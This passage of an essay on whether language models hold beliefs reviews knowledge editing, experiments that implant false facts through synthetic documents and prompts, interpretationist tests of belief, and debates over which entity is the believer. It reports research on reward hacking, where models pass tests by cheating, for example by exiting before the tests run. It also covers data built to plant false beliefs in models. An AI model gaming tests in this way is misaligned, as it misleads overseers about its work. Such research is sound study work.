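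This helps explain Ben's case. When he sees the diversion sign, he will turn round and feel foolish, because he already believed that the bridge was closed. Similarly, someone who sees the word "deny" immediately recognises it as an answer to the puzzle. But the linguist could think about the grammatical rule all afternoon without the stored version contributing to a conclusion about Chomsky. Integration is therefore a matter of degree, and no particular number of connections turns a state into a belief. There is still an important difference between two states that are not brought together at the right moment and two that cannot combine even when both are relevant and in view. Contradictory entries on facing pages of a medical chart are of the second kind, since they cannot combine until somebody reads them.

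### Facts that do not combine in language models

Language models have a weakness that resembles the puzzle about "deny". A model may correctly name someone's closest friend and give that friend's birth date, but fail when asked for the birth date of the person's closest friend. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that this happened even when models recalled 97% of the individual facts. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

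The failure mostly affects facts stored in the weights. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports tests of three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with their written reasoning switched off. The models answered correctly between 37% and 64% of the time when a question required two facts from memory, and at most 12% of the time when it required four or more, although they knew every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names so that memory could not help, all three models got at least 94% right on chains of up to three facts. An instance can evidently use text in its prompt much more freely than what it retains from training.

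The weakness matters less than these figures suggest, because in ordinary use a model can write down the friend's name and then look for the birth date. People also do long sums on paper, and nobody concludes that they lack beliefs about numbers. A finding by Karmim and colleagues is more troubling. Training models on combined facts about certain people helped with new questions about those people, but never with questions about people who had not appeared in such training. By contrast, a person's belief that the shop is shut combines with the belief about the sister's job even if the person has never had to connect the two before.

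### Changing one fact in a model

Researchers can also look for integration by changing something a model has learned and checking what else changes. Around 2022, they developed methods for rewriting a single fact without retraining the whole model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, use the example of making a model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. The best-known method, ROME, treats part of a layer as a table for looking things up. If *k* is the list of numbers that stands for Marie Curie at that point, and *W* is the layer's weights, then *Wk* is a list that leads the model towards "radium". ROME makes a small change to the weights, giving *W*′, so that

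*W*′*k* = *v*\*,

where *v*\* is a list that leads to "krypton". A later method, MEMIT, changes many facts at once.

These methods are very good at changing the answer to the question they target. But a person who came to believe that Curie discovered krypton would also stop crediting its real discoverers, William Ramsay and Morris Travers. Roi Cohen and colleagues built a test called RippleEdits, published in 2024, to check for such consequences. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the test's six criteria, which include whether a change carries over to logically related facts, whether it combines with other facts, whether it holds when the question uses another name for the subject, and whether unrelated facts stay the same. Studies of this kind have repeatedly found that edited models give the new answer but fail to draw its consequences.

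Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, generate such tests automatically by finding patterns in a large collection of facts. They report a gap of up to 24% between performance on the edited facts and on their supposed consequences. This is weak evidence about current models, because the results come from versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that did badly even on the direct questions. One version scored 16.4 out of 100 on edited facts and 8.7 on consequences. Some of the consequences are also doubtful. In their main example, changing the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian is supposed to change her husband's too, since spouses usually share a nationality. A sensible person who knew that her husband was the British politician John Profumo would not draw that conclusion.

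Holmov and colleagues explain the missing consequences by proposing that these edits hide the old fact instead of replacing it. They used thousands of edits to train a single "mask", a pattern that sets between 4.5% and 15.3% of the edited layer's weights to zero. When applied to edits not used in its training, the mask made the model prefer the original answer again in 68% to 82% of cases. The mask contained nothing about the particular facts, so the model must have retained them. The edited layer seems to produce such a strong signal that later layers attend only to it.

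If so, the experiments are better evidence about the editing methods than about whether models can have well-connected states. The old belief-like state about radium survived with its connections, as we would expect if it was integrated to begin with. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) also attributes the problem to the method, in this case ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning stores a new fact as an answer for the model to give, but for the next step of reasoning the model needs it as a subject about which it can retrieve further facts. When training stored facts in the second form, the model combined them more often than it combined facts it already knew.

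### Implanting a fact with documents

Another approach is to give a model thousands of documents that take the false fact for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this with prompting and surgical editing. They tried to implant 24 false facts, at four levels of plausibility, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, usually one fact at a time.

| Grade | Example of a false fact | What it conflicts with |
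|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

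For each fact, the researchers prepared a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it was true, including its background and likely effects. For the prompting method, they had another model write 20 persuasive prompts and kept the best one. For surgical editing, they broke the description into single-sentence changes and made them with AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME. For the third method, a model wrote 40,000 documents set in the imagined world, including textbook passages and news articles, and the researchers trained the Llama model on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

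The researchers then tested "belief depth", which they divide into generality, robustness and internal representation. One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. A hotter oven affects all three tasks, although none of the prompts included the right temperature for a cake.

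Prompted models and models trained on documents generally gave answers that fitted the false facts, though both did much worse on practical tasks involving egregious ones. The false facts could also affect answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Surgically edited models did badly on all these tests.

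When the researchers asked the model about the fact directly, training on many paraphrases of the same description worked about as well as training on varied documents, but it was much less effective at getting the model to use the fact in other contexts. A model can therefore repeat a statement reliably while making little use of it elsewhere, and someone who only asked it direct questions would not notice.

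To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted and surgically edited models often gave up the fact. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and sometimes tried to convince their opponent. The egregious facts were the main exception. The model with the wrong law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Ben's case is somewhat similar, since he had the wrong view of the bridge in the car despite having the right one in conversation.

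Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, and found that prompting it to reason for longer and more critically made little difference. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F. The model rarely reversed a position that appeared early in its reasoning. This could be a sign of firm belief, but it might equally show that the model was bad at checking itself.

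To test internal representation, they used linear probes of the kind researchers use to separate true statements from false ones. A standard probe classed most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the real facts they replaced as false. It did the same for prompted models, whose apparent beliefs had collapsed under questioning, so passing this test is little evidence of depth.

The researchers then built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and looked for any single direction that would separate the true from the false across all 60 subjects. They repeatedly trained the probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the one left out. It still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but among those implanted with documents, it missed all the ones about events after the training data ended and three of the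 five about earlier events. These were also the most plausible, and even the untrained model tended to favour the false versions of the later events, so implanting them was only a small achievement.

The probe's ability to pick out the other falsehoods does not prove that the model disbelieved them. Slocum and colleagues found that the artificial documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have been responding to traces of that wording. Similarly, a person's memory of a strange but true story might differ recognisably from their memory of a dull one.

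### False facts placed in a prompt

Training a new model for every false fact is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They generated thousands of false facts and up to several hundred documents about each. Each training example had a fact in the marked part, followed by a document that assumed the fact was true. They then tested the model on false facts that were not in the training data.

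The share of answers counted as showing belief rose from 0.09 for the original model, Qwen3-8B, to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. These figures are for simple questions about the fact, but the model also drew some indirect conclusions. For example, a model told that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas would have to use that fact to estimate the elevation of Canada's capital. On estimates like this, the trained model did nearly as well as models trained on documents about one particular fact, except when the fact concerned events after the original training data ended. The facts in the main tests came from the same generator as the training facts, and results were lower on false facts from two public collections.

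The belief was weaker when the model was challenged. The researchers asked the model whether a fact was accurate, then whether it was sure, and finally told it that authoritative references stated the opposite. Its answers still supported the fact more often than the original model's did, but less often than those of models trained on documents about that fact alone.

The meaning of these numbers depends on an unusual scoring rule. An answer counts as showing belief only if it follows the false fact and never mentions the prompt as the source, even in the model's written reasoning. In a smaller experiment with different training, the original model followed the false fact in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. Nearly three quarters of the answers that followed the fact therefore counted as failures because they cited the prompt.

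The rule is reasonable because a model that writes "according to the provided facts, the capital is New York City" may only be going along with the user, as someone would in a quiz about an imaginary country. Sutradhar and Roger wanted the model to treat the fact like something it had learned in training. But people often cite a source for what they believe. A nurse who says "her chart says she's allergic to penicillin" may well believe it, and mentioning the chart is more helpful than leaving it out.

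The rule is especially hard to defend for events after the training data ends. The model has no other source for these, so a careful believer in its position should mention the prompt. The new method fell furthest short of training on documents about a single fact for these events, and Sutradhar and Roger give the same explanation, that the model attributes such facts to the prompt because it had no prior knowledge of them. Some answers that counted as belief invented authorities to support the false fact. A model may leave out a source because it has lost track of where a claim came from, which is different from coming to believe the claim. The researchers separately report the answers that follow a fact and cite the prompt, so readers can apply a different rule.

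They then rewarded the model for following the fact without mentioning the prompt. It cited the prompt less after this, but they acknowledge that it may only have learned not to mention its source. To check, they used a method from Gurnee and colleagues that translates a model's inner activations into the words they point towards. Words such as "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared when the original model processed a false fact, but hardly appeared in the trained models. This is some evidence that the model was not secretly rejecting the fact, though an actor absorbed in a part might not be thinking "this is false" either.

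### What depth measures

Belief depth measures how closely an implanted fact resembles the facts that a model learned in ordinary training. The tests can show that an implanted fact has the same standing as the rest of what the model has learned, but they cannot by themselves show that the model believes any of it. Someone who thinks that the model does not believe even the facts from ordinary training can therefore accept every result so far.

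Generality is the strongest evidence for belief, because being usable across different tasks is a large part of a belief's functional role. A model might use 450°F when writing oven software and again when estimating a repair budget, while a chart could be used for both only if a programmer had foreseen both tasks. Generality is also evidence against part of the complaint that models only repeat sentences. Robustness is more ambiguous evidence. A doctor who drops a belief when a reliable reference book contradicts it still held that belief beforehand, and people can keep repeating a slogan through any amount of argument even if it plays little part in their thinking.

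*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) directly measures how well a model's other beliefs support a given belief. It uses the model's activations to estimate how far its support for a claim persists when it considers the claim alongside others. The study tested 12 models on three subjects and compared claims that a model held with the same probability. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, the less well-supported claims shifted more when a user challenged them. So a claim's connections to other claims matter beyond the model's confidence in it, which fits the idea that integration comes in degrees.

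A belief also affects what its holder learns later, which none of these tests covers. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to pass automatic tests by cheating, for instance by ending a program before the tests have run. Models that learn to cheat can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Earlier research had found that telling the model during training that such cheating was acceptable could prevent this wider misbehavior. Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same idea before that training, with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to discover flaws.

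The implanted belief seemed deep because the model approved of reward hacking when asked directly, applied the idea to related tasks, and defended it in debate. But when the researchers trained it to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. A person who really thought a practice was harmless would have no reason to behave worse in general after taking it up.

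Documents did shape later learning when they did not conflict with an existing association. In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. The model had not strongly associated the two beforehand. After learning to cheat, it gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions much more often. Jose and Stastny studied only one model and one training environment, and they suspect that the first set of documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and bad behaviour that those documents were meant to break.

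People can have the same sort of conflict. Marley-Payne discusses a visitor to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon who knows how strong the glass is and sincerely says it is safe, but trembles all the way across. Philosophers disagree about whether this visitor fully believes the walkway is safe. The model that approved of cheating is a similar case. Anyone who had only asked it questions would have thought its belief was secure.

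## Belief as whatever best predicts behaviour

A pharmacist who knows that a doctor believes a patient is allergic to penicillin can predict that the doctor will prescribe something else and will object if a nurse arrives with amoxicillin. The pharmacist doesn't need to know anything about the doctor's brain. Daniel Dennett, whose view is the best-known form of interpretationism, thought that being predictable in this way, from the beliefs others attribute to you, is what makes you a believer. If he was right, we can say what the doctor believes without first finding a sentence in the doctor's head or settling where its meaning came from, and the same is true of a machine.

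### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses its material and the laws of physics, for example to predict that a dropped phone will fall. The design stance assumes that it will work as its makers intended, so we can predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven without knowing its mechanism. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

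People who play chess against computers use the intentional stance all the time. Nobody can calculate a program's next move from its electronics, but a player who assumes that the program wants to win and that it has noticed the threat to its queen can often guess what it will do.

The assumption of rationality is essential. Bryan Wilder notes in a blog post on whether language models have beliefs that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour. If a doctor gives penicillin to a patient with a known allergy, we could always say that the doctor believes penicillin is water, or wants to harm the patient. Wilder's conclusion is that an explanation in terms of belief is useful only if the beliefs are roughly the ones a sensible agent would have.

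Dennett denied that his account made belief a convenient fiction. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They could foresee each movement of a stockbroker's lips as the broker ordered 500 shares over the phone. But unless they saw the broker as wanting the shares, they would not notice that countless other movements, such as typing the order, would have had the same result. Dennett concluded that they would have missed a real pattern.

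### Thermostats

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", took a similar view much further than most people would. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but not very useful, because we know how thermostats work. Ascribing beliefs is most useful for things whose structure we hardly know.

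McCarthy thought ascribing beliefs to a program could be useful even to a programmer with a complete listing of it. The programmer usually can't observe the program's exact state at a given moment, and simulating it might take a billion times too long. It may be quicker to diagnose a fault as a false belief and then look for the part of the program that represents that belief. Ordinary users do something similar. The maker of one electric blanket warned customers that a control left on a cold windowsill would "think" the entire room was cold and overheat the bed.

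He also preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, so that a thermostat could have beliefs without having beliefs about its beliefs or a sense of humour. He ascribed less to books, suggesting that a program for planning trips might have to treat them as having "a passive form of knowledge".

John Searle found this absurd. In a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three: that the room was too hot, that the room was too cold, and that the temperature was fine.

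Searle made his argument in 1980, in the article that introduced the Chinese room. He wrote that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not. If a theory implies otherwise, he argued, that implication is a counterexample to the theory. He added that people can hold beliefs nervously, dogmatically or superstitiously, which makes no sense for a thermostat.

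This is a good reason to reject any theory that treats thermostats as equal to people. It is less helpful for harder cases, because it depends on everyone agreeing in advance which things have beliefs, and people don't agree about language models.

Dennett replied that we should ascribe beliefs to something only when doing so improves our predictions of its behaviour. He pointed out that one could describe a lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that. Ascribing beliefs to the hospital chart likewise adds nothing to what we can already predict.

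A thermostat is only a slightly better candidate for having beliefs, since anyone who knows that it switches the heating on below 19°C can predict what it will do. If engineers let it check the weather forecast, detect who is at home and order fuel when the price is low, the rules needed to predict it would soon become unmanageable. People would naturally say that it turned the heating off because it thought everyone had gone out. Dennett saw no precise point in this series at which belief begins.

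### A machine made of stored answers

The philosopher Ned Block described a much harder case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In it, a team of programmers writes down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour and stores them all in a machine. When a user types a first message, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the user replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three messages, and so on. It would converse as sensibly as a person for the whole hour just by looking up each reply. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers.

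The machine is an especially awkward case for interpretationism. It is simply a record, like the hospital chart but with vastly more entries and a way of finding the right one. Yet someone could predict its replies very well by treating it as a rational person with ordinary beliefs.

The usual reply is that no such machine could exist. If a conversation lasts for 1,000 words, and only three words would be sensible at each point, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations to store, or about 10⁴⁷⁷, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that converses this well must therefore produce its answers without storing every conversation, for example by working out new answers from facts that it also uses elsewhere. For this reason, Dennett thought that a demanding conversation was an excellent practical test of a mind.

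Block expected this reply, and answered that his argument doesn't depend on whether the machine could be built. If having beliefs were just behaving in the right way, the machine would have them if it existed. If we think it would not, belief must depend partly on how the behaviour is produced. This seems right, and it is compatible with the point about size. In the real world, fluent conversation can be very good evidence of belief because lookup tables can't produce it, but then it is evidence about the process that produces the conversation.

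The argument from size applies to language models, which have far too few weights to store a reply to every possible conversation. They could still have memorised answers to common questions, such as what the capital of France is. A good behavioural test therefore has to use cases that a model is unlikely to have seen.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder carried out the most direct test so far of interpretationism for language models. They inferred degrees of belief from models' answers, without looking inside the models. For each case they put to a model, they assumed that it had a single hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1, for how strongly it believed that some unknown fact was true. They then asked whether *z* could account for everything the model said and did about the case.

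They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- In the medical cases, the model read a profile of a real American patient and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- The second set came from Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify a hidden enemy among them. The model read part of a game played by other models and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf.
- For the third, it read descriptions of social science experiments and judged which of two groups would have the higher average result.

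Each case came with 16 prompts, all about the same unknown fact.

| What the prompt asked for | Prompts | Example from the kidney cases |
|---|---|---|
| A probability | 1 | A number between 0 and 1 |
| A rating or range | 2 | "Very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| A plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| A decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% |
| A bet | 4 | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
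| A decision with error costs | 4 | Missing the disease costs twice as much as needless screening |

The last three examples in the table are the same problem in different words. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Accepting the bet gains 2 points with probability *p* and loses 1 point with probability 1 − *p*, so the average gain is

2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1,

which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. With the error costs, screening has an average cost of 1 − *p*, because it is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. Not screening has an average cost of 2*p*. Screening is cheaper when 1 − *p* is less than 2*p*, which is again when *p* is above 1/3. In general, if *r* is the size of the gain or the cost of a missed case, the threshold is 1/(*r* + 1). Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for *r*, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

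To connect *z* to a yes-or-no decision *a*, they used the formula

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β logit *z*.

The left side is the logit of the probability that the model outputs "yes", given *z*. The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0 when *p* is one half and grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. Each prompt has its own α and β, which together set the switching point, the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to output "yes" or "no". β also determines how sharply the probability changes around that point.

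Suppose the switching point is 1/3. If β is 4, the model will recommend screening about 94% of the time when *z* is 0.5 and about 6% when it is 0.2. If β is 1, the figures are 67% and 33%, so its decisions are much weaker evidence of what it believes. Because β must be positive, a higher degree of belief can never make the model less likely to recommend screening. A second formula ties *z* to the probabilities the model states, which puts *z* on a probability scale.

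Smolin and Wilder estimated these quantities from most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about probability.

Concordance and *R*² measured how well the predictions matched the answers. Concordance, a more general version of the AUC, is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. *R*² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Scores broadly rose with general ability, and highly capable models had concordances between 0.8 and 0.95 and *R*² values between 60% and 90%. In weak models, a higher *z* made a yes only slightly more likely, while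 strong models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed value of *z*.

The weak models were also more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one. This doesn't show that a model has no beliefs, since people who dislike risk do the same. In the strongest model, the effect largely disappeared.

Two further results support using a single hidden number for each case. Giving each case two numbers did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, a formula fitted to two of the domains and two of the three equivalent wordings also predicted decisions in the third domain with the third wording, with an *R*² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

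For the best models, the single probability a model stated in words when asked captured over 90% of the predictive performance of a *z* inferred from all the other available answers. Stated probabilities were a much poorer guide to what weak models would do. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found that simpler choices were also predictable. LLMs chose between two options with four graded attributes each, and a simple model of their past choices predicted new ones well.

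### Would a spreadsheet pass?

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. The sceptic's best argument may be that a spreadsheet would pass much of the same test. One column could hold each patient's probability of kidney disease, and the next a rule that recommends screening whenever the probability reaches the threshold. The formula 1/(*r* + 1) would convert bets and error costs into thresholds. Anyone who knew the probability could then predict every decision perfectly. Predicting the probability from the decisions would be slightly less accurate, because the decisions would only narrow it to a range, such as 10% to 20%. The spreadsheet's decisions would not vary with wording, and one number per patient would explain them all.

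In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed the theory behind some of Smolin and Wilder's assumptions. They prove that, on the cases tested, a system that meets their conditions behaves just like some roughly rational agent that really holds the stated belief. They describe this as closer to "failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving that the system has the belief. Wilder agrees that being predictable is not enough for belief.

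One difference is that somebody had to type the probabilities into the spreadsheet, whereas the model calculated them from a description of the patient. This difference is easy to remove, because doctors already use formulas that calculate the risk of a disease from a patient's age, weight and blood pressure. With such a formula in a third column, the spreadsheet could calculate the risk for patients nobody had considered before.

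More importantly, the spreadsheet couldn't handle a game of Werewolf, while the same language model handled all three domains. In each, it read unstructured text and applied its conclusion to whatever decision came up. Block's machine could do this too, but it can't exist, and a programmer who tried to extend the spreadsheet to every subject would eventually have to give it some general way of drawing conclusions from what it read.

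Dennett could also say that nobody needs to treat the spreadsheet as a believer, because its formulas are there to read. But by that reasoning, a large model would lose its beliefs if researchers learned to predict its answers from its weights, which nobody can yet do. That would be strange, and Dennett's Martians suggest that he would not have accepted it, since the pattern in human behaviour remains even for someone who can predict it from physics. The spreadsheet's behaviour has a pattern too, so an interpretationist should probably admit that it has something like a belief about each patient's kidneys, much as McCarthy said of the thermostat and the temperature, though the likeness is very slight because almost nothing else depends on the supposed belief.

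Because the prompts required each model to give its reasoning before its answer, a model could write down a probability, compare it with the threshold and follow the rule, as the spreadsheet does. This would still use the probability, but it would show only that the model can follow a procedure often described in its training text. The plain decisions are better evidence, because their prompts supply no threshold and the model has to use its own.

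### Words, bets and probabilities that disagree

Other studies have found much less agreement between what models say and what they do. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether an AI company would have revenue of $100 billion in 2027. They recorded each model's estimate of the probability, then told it a market's odds and asked it to bet. A model that gives a 60% chance when the market odds imply 45% should bet on yes. Each model bet on the side its estimate favoured at most 79% of the time in any condition, and in many conditions the GPT models bet on the wrong side most of the time.

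Most of the models bet on the right side when the question was whether a fair coin would land heads, and their bets stayed fairly consistent with one another when the researchers changed the goal of the betting, so the problem was not simply a failure to understand betting. A likelier explanation is that the betting prompt told the model to form its own estimate first, and this new estimate sometimes differed from the earlier one. When an estimate is close to the market's odds, a small difference is enough to change which side the model bets on. Seeing the market's odds might also have shifted the estimate, but this is a weaker explanation, because a forecaster who moves from 60% towards the market's 45% should make a smaller bet on yes, not a bet on no.

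These were also older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yamin and colleagues tested slightly newer ones on four medical tasks and found a subtler gap. A model might say that each of two patients has a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnose it in only one of them. If the patients it diagnoses are ill more often than others it gave the same probability, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. The study found this extra information in every model's decisions on every task.

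The gap varied by model. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability made predictions of the true diagnosis about 15% more accurate on average for Llama-4 Scout, but only about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. The stronger models' stated probabilities were therefore fairly good, though imperfect, summaries of whatever guided their decisions. Smolin and Wilder ran a related check on *z* and found only small gaps for highly capable models.

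A model's probabilities can also conflict with each other. Suppose a model says that 10% of patients are allergic to a drug, that half of those will react to it, and that 1% of the others will too. The probability that a random patient reacts must then be

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059,

or about 6%. A model that answers 20% has broken the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested how well seven leading models obeyed this law and found that their coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Longer reasoning made no difference. Where a model was persistently incoherent, the problem was specific to particular questions, and its answers to those questions were more likely to be wrong.

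Some of these errors are rare in recent models and others are not. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never rated two events together as more probable than one of them alone when tested in English. But when a question changed the strength of some cause, both models' answers moved in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

People make the same kinds of error, so these errors alone do not show that models have no beliefs. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Nobody inferred that they had no beliefs about Linda. Incoherence is also not always harmful. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that models using learned rules of thumb to take account of evidence often performed better than they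 would have by calculating exactly from their own probabilities. The probabilities a model can state may sometimes lead to worse results than the habits it acts on.

These results limit what an interpretationist can claim. A degree of belief explains a strong model's decisions well when they all concern one yes-or-no fact about one case. It explains much less about how the model's judgements on related facts fit together, which matters just as much for predicting what a person will do.

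### Which thing holds the belief

A model's answers may sometimes disagree because they come from different believers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) separates two tests of coherence. Asking a model for the probabilities of related future events in separate conversations tests whether all its answers fit a single coherent set of probabilities. Asking for them all in one conversation tests only whether the model is coherent within that conversation, so a model could fail the first test and still pass the second. If two doctors gave incompatible probabilities, we would not call either of them inconsistent. Whether failing the first test counts as inconsistency therefore depends on whether the believer is the model, which is the same in every conversation, or the instance, which exists in only one.

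Smolin and Wilder investigated this with a branching experiment on two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They took 30 cases from each domain and had the model reason about each one five separate times without giving a probability. They then started five new instances from each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain. Typically, about half of the variation among answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning the instance had inherited. For example, an instance that had come to suspect a player of being a werewolf tended to keep suspecting that player.

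But the instances had something in common, like doctors who trained at the same hospital and then thought about a patient separately. Answers from one line of reasoning usually helped to predict decisions made after another, though answers from the same line were better predictors.

Philosophers have proposed several candidates for the believer. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses a detailed 2025 account by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers argues that the model itself is a poor candidate because it is an abstract mathematical function, does not change during a conversation and behaves too differently from one conversation to the next. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a conversation may run on computers in New York at one moment and Texas the next, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once.

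The remaining candidate is the instance, but companies sometimes switch models mid-conversation. Chalmers therefore prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin object that a new model receives only the text. They cite an experiment in which Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" was active before Claude began the new line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. A different model taking over halfway would have to build its own inner states from the text, and might end the line with "habit" instead. So Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models replaces one mind with another.

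Whether replacing the model matters depends on what belief is. If beliefs are inner representations, replacing all of them at once looks like replacing the believer. An interpretationist has less reason for concern, because predictions that relied on the old belief will still succeed if the new model continues to treat the patient as allergic to penicillin, for the same reasons and with the same effects.

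The believer might also be a persona, a stable character that a model adopts, with its own pattern of beliefs and values. One example is the helpful assistant that most people talk to. Beckmann and Butlin discuss another, called Aura, which claims to be conscious and can emerge gradually in a long conversation. In a small experiment, they led the model Qwen 3 32B into this persona and asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they edited the activations stored from its earlier replies, without changing the text, it called itself a language model every time. The persona evidently depended on more than the words of the conversation.

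If a persona is the believer, we must still decide whether it is the same believer in every conversation. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the idea that it is, but note that one user might tell Aura that an election went one way while another user tells it the opposite, so the same mind would believe both. They compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. The comparison doesn't help much, because a person's new belief normally replaces the old one, whereas information from one conversation may never reach the other.

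A language model's beliefs may not all belong to the same thing. It is natural to attribute general knowledge from training to the model, or to a persona it reliably adopts, and news from a prompt to the instance. We don't need this distinction for people, because a doctor's general knowledge and the morning's news about a patient end up in the same head.

### Belief with an asterisk

In 2022, Murray Shanahan compared what a bare language model knows to what an encyclopedia knows, but he did not object to the intentional stance as a way of speaking. People say a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, without meaning it literally. He thought speaking this way about language models was risky because they resemble people so closely that users may forget the words are figurative. For Shanahan, a genuine believer must share a world with others and be able to check its beliefs against that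 world, which a system that only continues text cannot do.

He accepted that connecting a model to cameras, sources of information or a robot's body would make it more appropriate to speak of belief. Many models can now search the web, run software and inspect the results, so his reason for refusing to speak of belief applies less to them than to the systems he described.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests a compromise in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, comparing beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to act, think and feel in certain ways, whatever goes on in the brain to produce them. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, avoid wearing them, and think a little less of a friend's taste after seeing the friend in a pair. But Schwitzgebel also includes conscious experiences, such as feeling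 revulsion at the sight of them, so a system that behaved perfectly and experienced nothing would be at most a borderline believer. Unlike a purely behavioural theory, his account can therefore avoid crediting Block's machine with full belief.

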